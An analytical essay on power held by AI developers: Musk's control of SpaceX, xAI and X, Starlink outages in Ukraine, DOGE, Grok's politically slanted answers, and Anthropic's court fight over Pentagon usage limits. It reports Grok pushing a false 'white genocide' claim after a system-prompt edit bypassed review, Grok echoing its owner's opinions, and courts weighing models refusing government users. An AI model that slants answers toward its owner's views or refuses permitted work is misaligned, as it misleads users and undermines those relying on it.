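Elon Musk has the control at SpaceX that he asked for but did not get at OpenAI, whose board he left in 2018. SpaceX launches rockets, runs the satellite internet network Starlink, owns the social network X and trains the AI model Grok. Musk is its founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He does not need anyone else's agreement, unlike Anthropic's founders, who have to agree among themselves before they can use their controlling vote.

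Musk has also had more opportunities to use such power than the head of any other frontier developer. Since 2022 he has decided where an army could connect to the internet and spent four months advising a president, and his chatbot has given political answers that echoed his own views. Most of this had little to do with advanced AI, so it is fairly direct evidence of what a developer can do with a starting advantage alone.

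### Who can remove Musk

SpaceX filed for its stock market listing on 20 May 2026, when Musk held 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's revised prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out two classes of share. Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Musk owns, carry ten. Class B holders therefore outvote everyone else if they own more than one eleventh of the company.

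SpaceX sold about 556 million Class A shares at $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 83 million (SpaceX, 2026). Newspapers reported different totals for the money raised because only the higher figure includes these extra shares. The offering left Musk with roughly 82.3% of the votes. His share of the company's value was much smaller, about 42% according to a letter from fund overseers that Fortune (2026) describes.

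Musk can already vote 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that become fully his only if the company meets performance and other conditions, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class B holders, voting separately, also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Musk could therefore hold less than half of the overall vote and still choose most of the board, provided he kept most of the Class B shares.

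Only Class B holders can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive. The fund overseers concluded that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, as saying that such a rule is "not common", because boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's directors could not fire Musk even unanimously, whereas OpenAI's directors were able to fire Sam Altman, although he was later reinstated.

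Shareholders have few other ways to restrain Musk. To sue on the company's behalf, they must together own 3% of its shares. Buying 3% of just the shares sold in June would have cost about $2.6 billion, and the threshold applies to all the company's shares. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, shareholders must also own 3%, have held it for six months, and canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The charter lets Musk own businesses that compete with SpaceX and take opportunities to them instead. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents large funds, objected in a letter to the board that the ten-vote shares and the separate right to elect directors reinforce each other.

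Investors could read all this before they bought shares, and many probably wanted Musk in charge. The company tells them that it depends heavily on him, and a founder nobody can dismiss may be more willing to spend years on a reusable rocket. But investors can consent only for their own money, and soldiers who rely on Starlink and people who read X have no vote in SpaceX. The main outside restraints come from governments, which license its launches, allot its radio spectrum and buy its services.

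### What the mergers joined

Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The mergers made it easier to use one business to support another, because one company now owns the satellites, the data centres and the model, and one board approves spending on all of them. They did not give Musk a new kind of power, since he already controlled SpaceX, xAI and X.

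SpaceX's Starlink business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while its AI business lost $6.4 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending on AI. Governments and households that pay for satellite internet are therefore helping to fund Grok, a frontier model, although SpaceX also needs borrowed money and new investors to cover the cost.

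X gives Grok recent posts to draw on and a large audience. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly active accounts across X and Grok in March 2026, of which 117 million used Grok's AI features. Some of these accounts may be bots. SpaceX also sells Grok to government agencies. Each year since 2023, it has launched more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit worldwide, so a rival satellite operator may have to rely on SpaceX to launch its satellites.

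In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic, a rival AI developer, about 325,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls the arrangement a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) notes that the formal announcement did not include this condition.

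Musk may not need such a clause. According to SpaceX, the agreements run to May 2029, but after the first three months either side can end them on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he later described a 180-day term, with 90 days' notice after that. Under either version, he could take a large amount of capacity from Anthropic, a competitor, within the year. He would lose a customer worth $15 billion a year, which is a good reason not to. Losing the capacity would also hurt Anthropic less if it had found other suppliers by then.

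### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

Ukraine asked Musk for Starlink terminals on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and deliveries started on 28 February, according to Hainaut (2026). A terminal is a dish about the size of a pizza box that connects to satellites, so it works where shelling has destroyed cables and masts. Ukrainian units came to rely on Starlink to talk to one another, fly drones and aim artillery. The European Union had no comparable system to offer.

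On the night of 16 September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones (small unmanned boats) towards Russian warships at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection 70 km from the target. Ukrainian officials could not persuade Musk to provide a connection, and Ukraine had to modify the drones. Euromaidan Press' *UP: Elon Musk indeed thwarted Ukrainian attack on Crimea by blocking Starlink* attributes this account to the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda.

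A year later, Walter Isaacson wrote in a biography of Musk that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk denied it, posting that week that the regions in question "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything" (Fortune, 2023). He said he had refused an emergency request to extend Starlink to Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then conceded that his version was wrong.

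Musk soon added a legal reason, telling a conference that US sanctions on Russia barred coverage near Crimea without the US president's permission (Court, 2023, *Musk says he didn't turn on Starlink near Crimea*). He also complained that Ukraine had given SpaceX no advance warning (Snopes, 2023). The sanctions and his own unwillingness could both explain the refusal, since he could have asked Washington for permission and may not have wanted to. But his first posts presented the refusal as his own choice, and he mentioned the sanctions only after people had criticised that choice.

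Ukrainian officials have also given inconsistent accounts. Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of military intelligence, confirmed in September 2023 that Starlink had not worked near Crimea "for a certain time" but doubted that Musk had "operated some mythical buttons", according to Telishevska's *Budanov confirmed that for some time Starlink did not work near Crimea*. Later that month he accused Musk of turning off the coverage, according to Republic World's *Ukraine's intelligence chief accuses Musk of 'turning off' Starlink coverage over Crimea* (2023). The sudden loss of signal doesn't show whether someone cut the coverage, because a boat leaving a coverage zone would lose its connection just as abruptly. SpaceX could settle the question by publishing its coverage maps for that week.

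The evidence that Musk cut off existing service is stronger for southern Ukraine. In July 2025 Reuters published an investigation, which Daily Asian Age reprinted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that around 30 September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said the encirclement of a Russian position at Beryslav "stalled entirely". Ukraine later took both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

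A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or why Musk gave the order. Its sources believed he feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a fear that some senior US officials shared. The outage itself seems well supported, since several Ukrainians separately described losing service at the front. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from three anonymous sources, and their explanation of his motive is partly guesswork.

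Marciniak's four conditions for dangerous private power all held in Ukraine that month. The army could not do without the service or replace it. Its soldiers did not know whether they were facing a fault, sabotage or a decision, and Pentagon officials could tell them little. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk was not working under a military contract when he refused the Crimea request, so nobody could review his decisions. Musk alone could therefore decide whether Ukraine attacked a fleet and, if Reuters is right, how fast it advanced on land.

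It is harder to say whether Musk used that power for narrow ends. Avoiding a nuclear war would benefit nearly everyone, and no one has documented SpaceX making money from either decision. But Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, blamed the Crimea refusal on Musk's ignorance and ego, and argued that the ships he spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Musk probably acted on a sincere judgement about the public good, but he was making a private decision about somebody else's war, and the people who suffered the consequences could not appeal against it.

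### Attempts to depend less on Starlink

The US government tried to solve the problem with contracts. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in September 2023 that future agreements might need to state explicitly that the military could use a product in war. By then, the Pentagon had signed a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine. Such a contract gives the buyer terms it can enforce, but it also gives the US government a say over Ukraine's connection.

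This became a worry in February 2025, when Reuters reported that US negotiators had threatened to cut Ukraine off from Starlink unless it signed a deal on critical minerals. Musk denied the report, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Eutelsat can't match Starlink's scale in Ukraine, CEO admits*. In March he promised that Starlink would never turn off its terminals, however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine, and added that the country's "entire front line would collapse" without them. He presumably meant to reassure people, but his statement also showed how much depended on his promise. The head of the French satellite company Eutelsat described a dependence "that can be decided in the White House" or at Trump's private residence, according to Euromaidan Press' *"We can't replace Starlink in Ukraine," Eutelsat CEO says* (2025).

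European governments looked for substitutes for Starlink. Germany paid for Eutelsat's service in Ukraine, and the company hoped to add between 5,000 and 10,000 terminals quickly, according to Fidelity's *Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*. Even 10,000 would have replaced at most a fifth of the more than 50,000 Starlink terminals Ukraine had received by then. The EU's own satellite network, IRIS², will not be fully in place until the 2030s, and UNITED24 Media describes a smaller system, Govsatcom, as a stopgap. By May 2026, Ukraine could also rely on Eutelsat's satellites, according to Hainaut. A second supplier weakens a threat to cut off service, even if that supplier could carry only the most urgent traffic.

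Ukraine has also gained some say over who may use Starlink on its territory. Russian units had been buying smuggled terminals, and in early February 2026 SpaceX agreed with the Ukrainian authorities to cut them off (Kolomychenko, 2026). Ukraine drew up a list of its own registered terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. By the dates in DroneXL (2026), this came nine days after a drone attack on a Ukrainian train on 27 January, whereas a joint effort with the Pentagon in 2024 had taken months. *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, from bne IntelliNews, quotes an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister as saying that Russian units had "lost all control" and reports him saying that they had stopped assaults in many places. He is not a neutral source, but losing a network that Russian units had built their communications around must have hurt them.

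This time a government at war chose the terminals and SpaceX carried out its choice, so the cutoff is hard to call a use of power for narrow ends. But SpaceX still runs the network and could presumably ignore the government's list. Poland's foreign minister thanked Musk personally, saying "better late than never", which suggests he saw both the delay and its end as Musk's decisions.

### Four months in the White House

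President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff. Musk, who had spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans win in 2024, became its public leader. Government lawyers told a court that he was only a senior adviser with no formal authority to make decisions. In practice, DOGE staff moved into agencies, examined their records and pressed them to dismiss staff and cancel contracts. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts at the time, so Musk was helping to reshape a government that both bought from his company and regulated it.

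Courts restrained DOGE only in part. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland, Theodore Chuang, found that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by directing the shutdown of the US foreign aid agency without holding an office that gave him the authority to do so. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later because it thought the government would probably show that he had acted as an adviser. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while another case continued. Musk's lack of a formal post helped his defence, because a court may be able to trace a decision only to the official who signed it.

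The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that the US Treasury had given a DOGE associate access to federal payment systems without following all of its own security controls, and that DOGE's team had not always followed the Treasury's rules, according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026). At the National Labor Relations Board, however, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that DOGE staff on loan to the agency had not accessed its computer systems between mid-April and late July 2025.

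DOGE also overstated its results. On its website, it claimed $110 billion in savings from contracts, grants and leases, but GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. Of the 264 leases DOGE listed for termination, 108 were already ending before DOGE existed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department contract that nobody cancelled. DOGE officials did not answer GAO's requests for information.

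These audits tested security and accounting, so they cannot show whether Musk used his position to help his companies. Trump had also campaigned on cutting spending and won. The case that Musk served narrow ends therefore rests on a serious conflict of interest, which is weaker than proof that SpaceX won a contract or a ruling because he asked for it. Even so, ordinary officials face strict rules about such conflicts because private favours are hard to prove afterwards.

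Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, when his temporary appointment was running out, and within days he and Trump were attacking each other in public. Musk criticised the president's main spending bill and announced plans for a new party. Trump threatened to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and in July he signed the bill. Musk's government role had depended entirely on the president's goodwill. Once he lost that, his donations and his audience on X were not enough to stop the bill.

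Trump could end Musk's access in a week, but the government would have needed years to replace SpaceX's rockets, so the company's position as a supplier proved more durable. During the quarrel, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts and critical cargo. He soon withdrew the threat, but Reuters reports that NASA's lawyers felt they had to work out whether it counted as notice to end the contract. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, called for "contractual assurances" that he would not cut off the government. Neither man carried out his threat in full. SpaceX still held major contracts with NASA and the Defense Department when it filed for its listing a year later, and in September 2026 Musk signed the White House's accord on AI.

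### Grok and its owner's opinions

X users can question Grok publicly by tagging its account. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are being systematically exterminated, in replies to unrelated questions. In one case described in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. Grok wrote in one reply that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. According to SpaceDaily, Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

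xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that somebody had made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change was to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. A person with access can edit a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and the edit then affects every user at once. xAI said the change had got round its normal review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), but it did not name the person responsible.

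The company reversed the change and promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see later changes. The company had given much the same explanation in February (The Decoder, 2025), after somebody told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

In May, somebody instructed Grok to push a political theme, a clear case of using a chatbot for narrow ends. It is not known whether Musk was involved. The theme was one of his own, but an employee hoping to please or embarrass him might also have chosen it. Users noticed within hours because the instruction worked so badly. If it had only slightly changed the emphasis of answers about South Africa, it might have stayed in place for months.

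In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, asked it whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and watched it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". He guessed that when a user asks for the model's opinion, it looks for what its owner has said.

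xAI's explanation was similar. Asked what it thought, the model worked out that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company changed the prompt to tell Grok not to base its views on Musk's public statements, because that was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and it promised a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder (2025).

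It is quite plausible that nobody planned this, in which case Musk was not using Grok for his own ends that time. But an accident like this could still spread his opinions to millions of people. It could happen more easily at a company that the public identifies with one man, because the text a model learns from reflects that association.

Other changes to Grok's politics were deliberate. Musk has long complained that rival chatbots lean left, and he set out to make Grok different. On 10 July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates, one of his regular concerns. The New York Times reported the exchange that September. It had also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok, and found that by July more than half of the answers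 had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

These results fit Musk pulling Grok towards his own views and only partly succeeding. He would answer that he was correcting a bias, and making a left-leaning model more neutral would also move it right. The birth-rate answer is harder to defend that way, since he replaced one debatable opinion with his own. The tests did not measure whether Grok's readers changed their minds, so they show an attempt to influence people through Grok but not how much influence it had.

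Nobody has forced xAI to reverse the deliberate changes, and it is unclear who could. SpaceX's directors could object, but Musk chooses them. Users who dislike the answers can switch to another chatbot. The published prompts, if complete, would help outsiders catch another edit like the one in May. They would not reveal a slant that xAI had trained into the model, which researchers can find only by asking the model the same questions repeatedly.

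## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who decides how the military uses a model

Musk could refuse Ukraine a connection near Crimea because SpaceX runs its own satellites and Ukraine had no other provider. Anthropic was in a much weaker position when it tried, in early 2026, to bar the US military from two uses of Claude. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two lawsuits then made many of the emails and memos public, so outsiders can follow the dispute almost day by day.

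### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. It also gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the lawsuits.

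The military used a version called Claude Gov under looser rules than the public's. Its users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it delivered a finished model, could not see what soldiers asked it, and could not switch it off.

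In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, an agency can lawfully collect many scattered facts about a person, but it has never had enough analysts to piece them together for a whole population. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

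Michael later gave two reasons for distrusting Anthropic beyond the wording of the contract. He said that at a December 2025 meeting its leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a military contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to prevent it.

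### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered in January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which means finding that it endangers national security and shutting it out of certain government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

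Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have applied to a cloud company that sold storage to the army and rented chips to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

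Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. They were based on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before, calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March but had to use two courts, because challenges under the later law go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

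| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
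| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, 2–1 |

The two spring rulings were provisional. Lin suspended the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judges called the questions "novel and difficult" and agreed to hear the case quickly.

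In August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 definition. Congress had written that law against covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government offered no evidence of how it could do so, and by the summer had stopped defending the claim. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new model before using it, and that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The difference was that Anthropic had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

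She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not shown that he considered any milder measure. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the department's rules assign such assessments to its under secretary for intelligence. She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Her order left the department free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

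The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Lin's order, one such case occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

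The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but thought a risk remained because the military will want newer models, and Anthropic's training shapes each of them. The judges took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They therefore concluded that Hegseth did not have to examine every use of Claude separately before cutting ties with Anthropic. They considered the lack of advance notice harmless because Anthropic later saw the supporting documents and responded to them without changing Hegseth's mind.

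Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" with words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only acts meant to subvert and deceive. On that reading, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions is doing neither. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a threat.

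Henderson's reading seems better. Almost all complex software contains restrictions that its maker chose and that might block a user at a bad moment, so the majority's definition could cover a large share of the department's suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The majority's point about future versions is still serious, because a buyer can test a model on thousands of prompts and miss the one situation in which it refuses.

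The courts disagree less than the results suggest. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They disagree about free speech, where they drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without punishment, and that the department acted only after the company rejected a contract term. Lin pointed out that the two limits had also been in force for two years without Anthropic being punished, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei criticised the government's position in public.

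The timing does not show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism or to its refusal of the term, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, which supports the majority's view, though newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, because he gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The attempted boycott, which only Lin had to rule on, is also hard to explain as a disagreement over one clause.

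Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, but the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the military's systems, including those that contractors run.

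### What the refusal cost, and who took the work

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

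The injunction limited the damage after 26 March. Reuters reports that Anthropic has since said the designation cost it billions in lost business, but it is hard to know how fast the company would otherwise have grown. It is also unclear what happened to its government contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic, while the government's lawyers argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

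The $200 million mattered little by comparison, since Anthropic takes in that much in little more than a day at its third-quarter rate. The larger danger was that customers with no stake in the dispute would leave to protect their own government work. That danger outlasted the injunction. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

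OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, and Fox News reports that it covers classified systems. Altman said the agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance and requires human responsibility for the use of force. If so, the department accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had rejected from Anthropic. The wording may matter a lot, though, since a clause that only restates existing law adds no new limit. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, having just lost the customer to OpenAI, but the department had strongly resisted any limit beyond the law in its talks with him.

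The military already relied considerably on Claude. Contractors had built the model into products they sold to the government, and Fox News describes it as "deeply embedded in military workflows". The department gave itself up to six months to remove Claude and ordered Anthropic to keep supplying it until then. That order seems odd if the department suspected Anthropic of planning sabotage, but it makes sense if the department could not switch immediately. This evidence does not show how badly operations would have suffered without Claude.

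### Who should set the limits

The government's case does not depend on Hegseth's conduct. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote on its usage policy. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a company may not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

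This argument is stronger when applied to other companies. Many people who worry about AI support Amodei's two limits, but a developer with worse judgement or a financial interest in the outcome would have the same right to set limits. Another supplier might forbid the military from using its model to defend an ally because it sells to that ally's enemy.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon, possibly during a missile attack. If suppliers defined these terms differently, a commander might not know which systems would work. An enemy with no such restrictions would have an advantage because of limits that American voters had not chosen.

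Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company is ordinarily free to refuse a customer. Amodei did not ask to direct operations, and he offered to help the department stop using Anthropic's models. They can also argue that requiring use to be "lawful" protects people less than it seems to. In national security matters, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law permits, often in secret, and a court may rule years later or never. A promise to use a model only lawfully can therefore amount to a promise to use it as the administration sees fit.

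The more serious worry is that those in office could use AI for their own ends. Suppose a president wanted files on every organiser of the opposing party. Until now he would have needed many analysts and technicians, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. If AI can replace the people rulers depend on, fewer people will be able to object, and the company supplying the AI may be one of the last that can. Elections are a poor safeguard against this, because the surveillance could help the president win the next one.

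The government's argument supports its right to choose another supplier, which neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed, but it is a much weaker justification for labeling Anthropic a security risk. The department replied that ending its own contract would still leave Claude in products it buys from contractors. That is a real problem, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to exclude subcontractors. Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from its private customers went far beyond what was needed to protect the chain of command.

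The argument for refusal has a different weakness, because a single refusal may prevent very little. If five companies sell similar models and four accept any lawful use, the government can still do whatever the fifth declined to help with. A refusal may make the public aware of the issue, as Anthropic's did, but it works as a check only if other suppliers also refuse or cannot do the job. The designation makes it riskier for them to refuse. In a brief that Lin cited, trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

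### Which side had the leverage

Anthropic's leverage came from the quality of its model and how hard it was to replace. This leverage explains why Hegseth considered compelling the company to keep working, and why Michael was still negotiating after calling it a threat. But it could not make the department accept the two limits once the department had decided to reject them. The department found another supplier the same day and was prepared to go through a six-month transition. Judged by this outcome, Anthropic had much less power over the state than its place in military systems suggested.

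Anthropic also had less power than SpaceX, which runs its own network, because the Pentagon held a copy of Claude that Anthropic could neither monitor nor alter. A developer that supplied the military only through its own data centres could cut off access, which is presumably one reason a careful defence ministry would insist on a copy.

The government had more ways to apply pressure than Anthropic did, and could use them faster. Besides being a large customer, it can influence other customers, label a company a danger, and ask judges to defer to it on security. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks. Trump and Hegseth issued their orders in one afternoon, while Anthropic took 27 days to obtain an injunction and six months to obtain a judgment, even though the government was not willing to defend any legal basis for part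 of what Anthropic was challenging. Anthropic could wait, but a smaller company that was losing customers might have had to give in during the first week.

The courts restrained the government, and the full D.C. Circuit may restrain it further. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the military to accept limits on how it uses the company's model. This evidence suggests that power is more likely to gather in the executive branch than in a developer acting alone. Developers that agree to the government's terms would get a share of that power. They gain contracts and experience inside classified systems, while a rival that refuses the terms loses both. The result could be a state that commands its suppliers, or a partnership in which neither side has much reason to expose what the other is doing.

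Competition between developers contributed heavily to that outcome, so it could change if they stopped competing on this point. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some people who build rival models would back common limits, although their employers had not agreed to any. The outcome could also change if one company had something the government badly wanted and could not get elsewhere. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials, and according to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

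## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 withdrawal: who gets a powerful model first

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it decided on its own to give the model to about 50 organisations instead of putting it on general sale. By August the US government had forced two newer Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks, asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, and drawn up a framework for early access that it refuses to publish.

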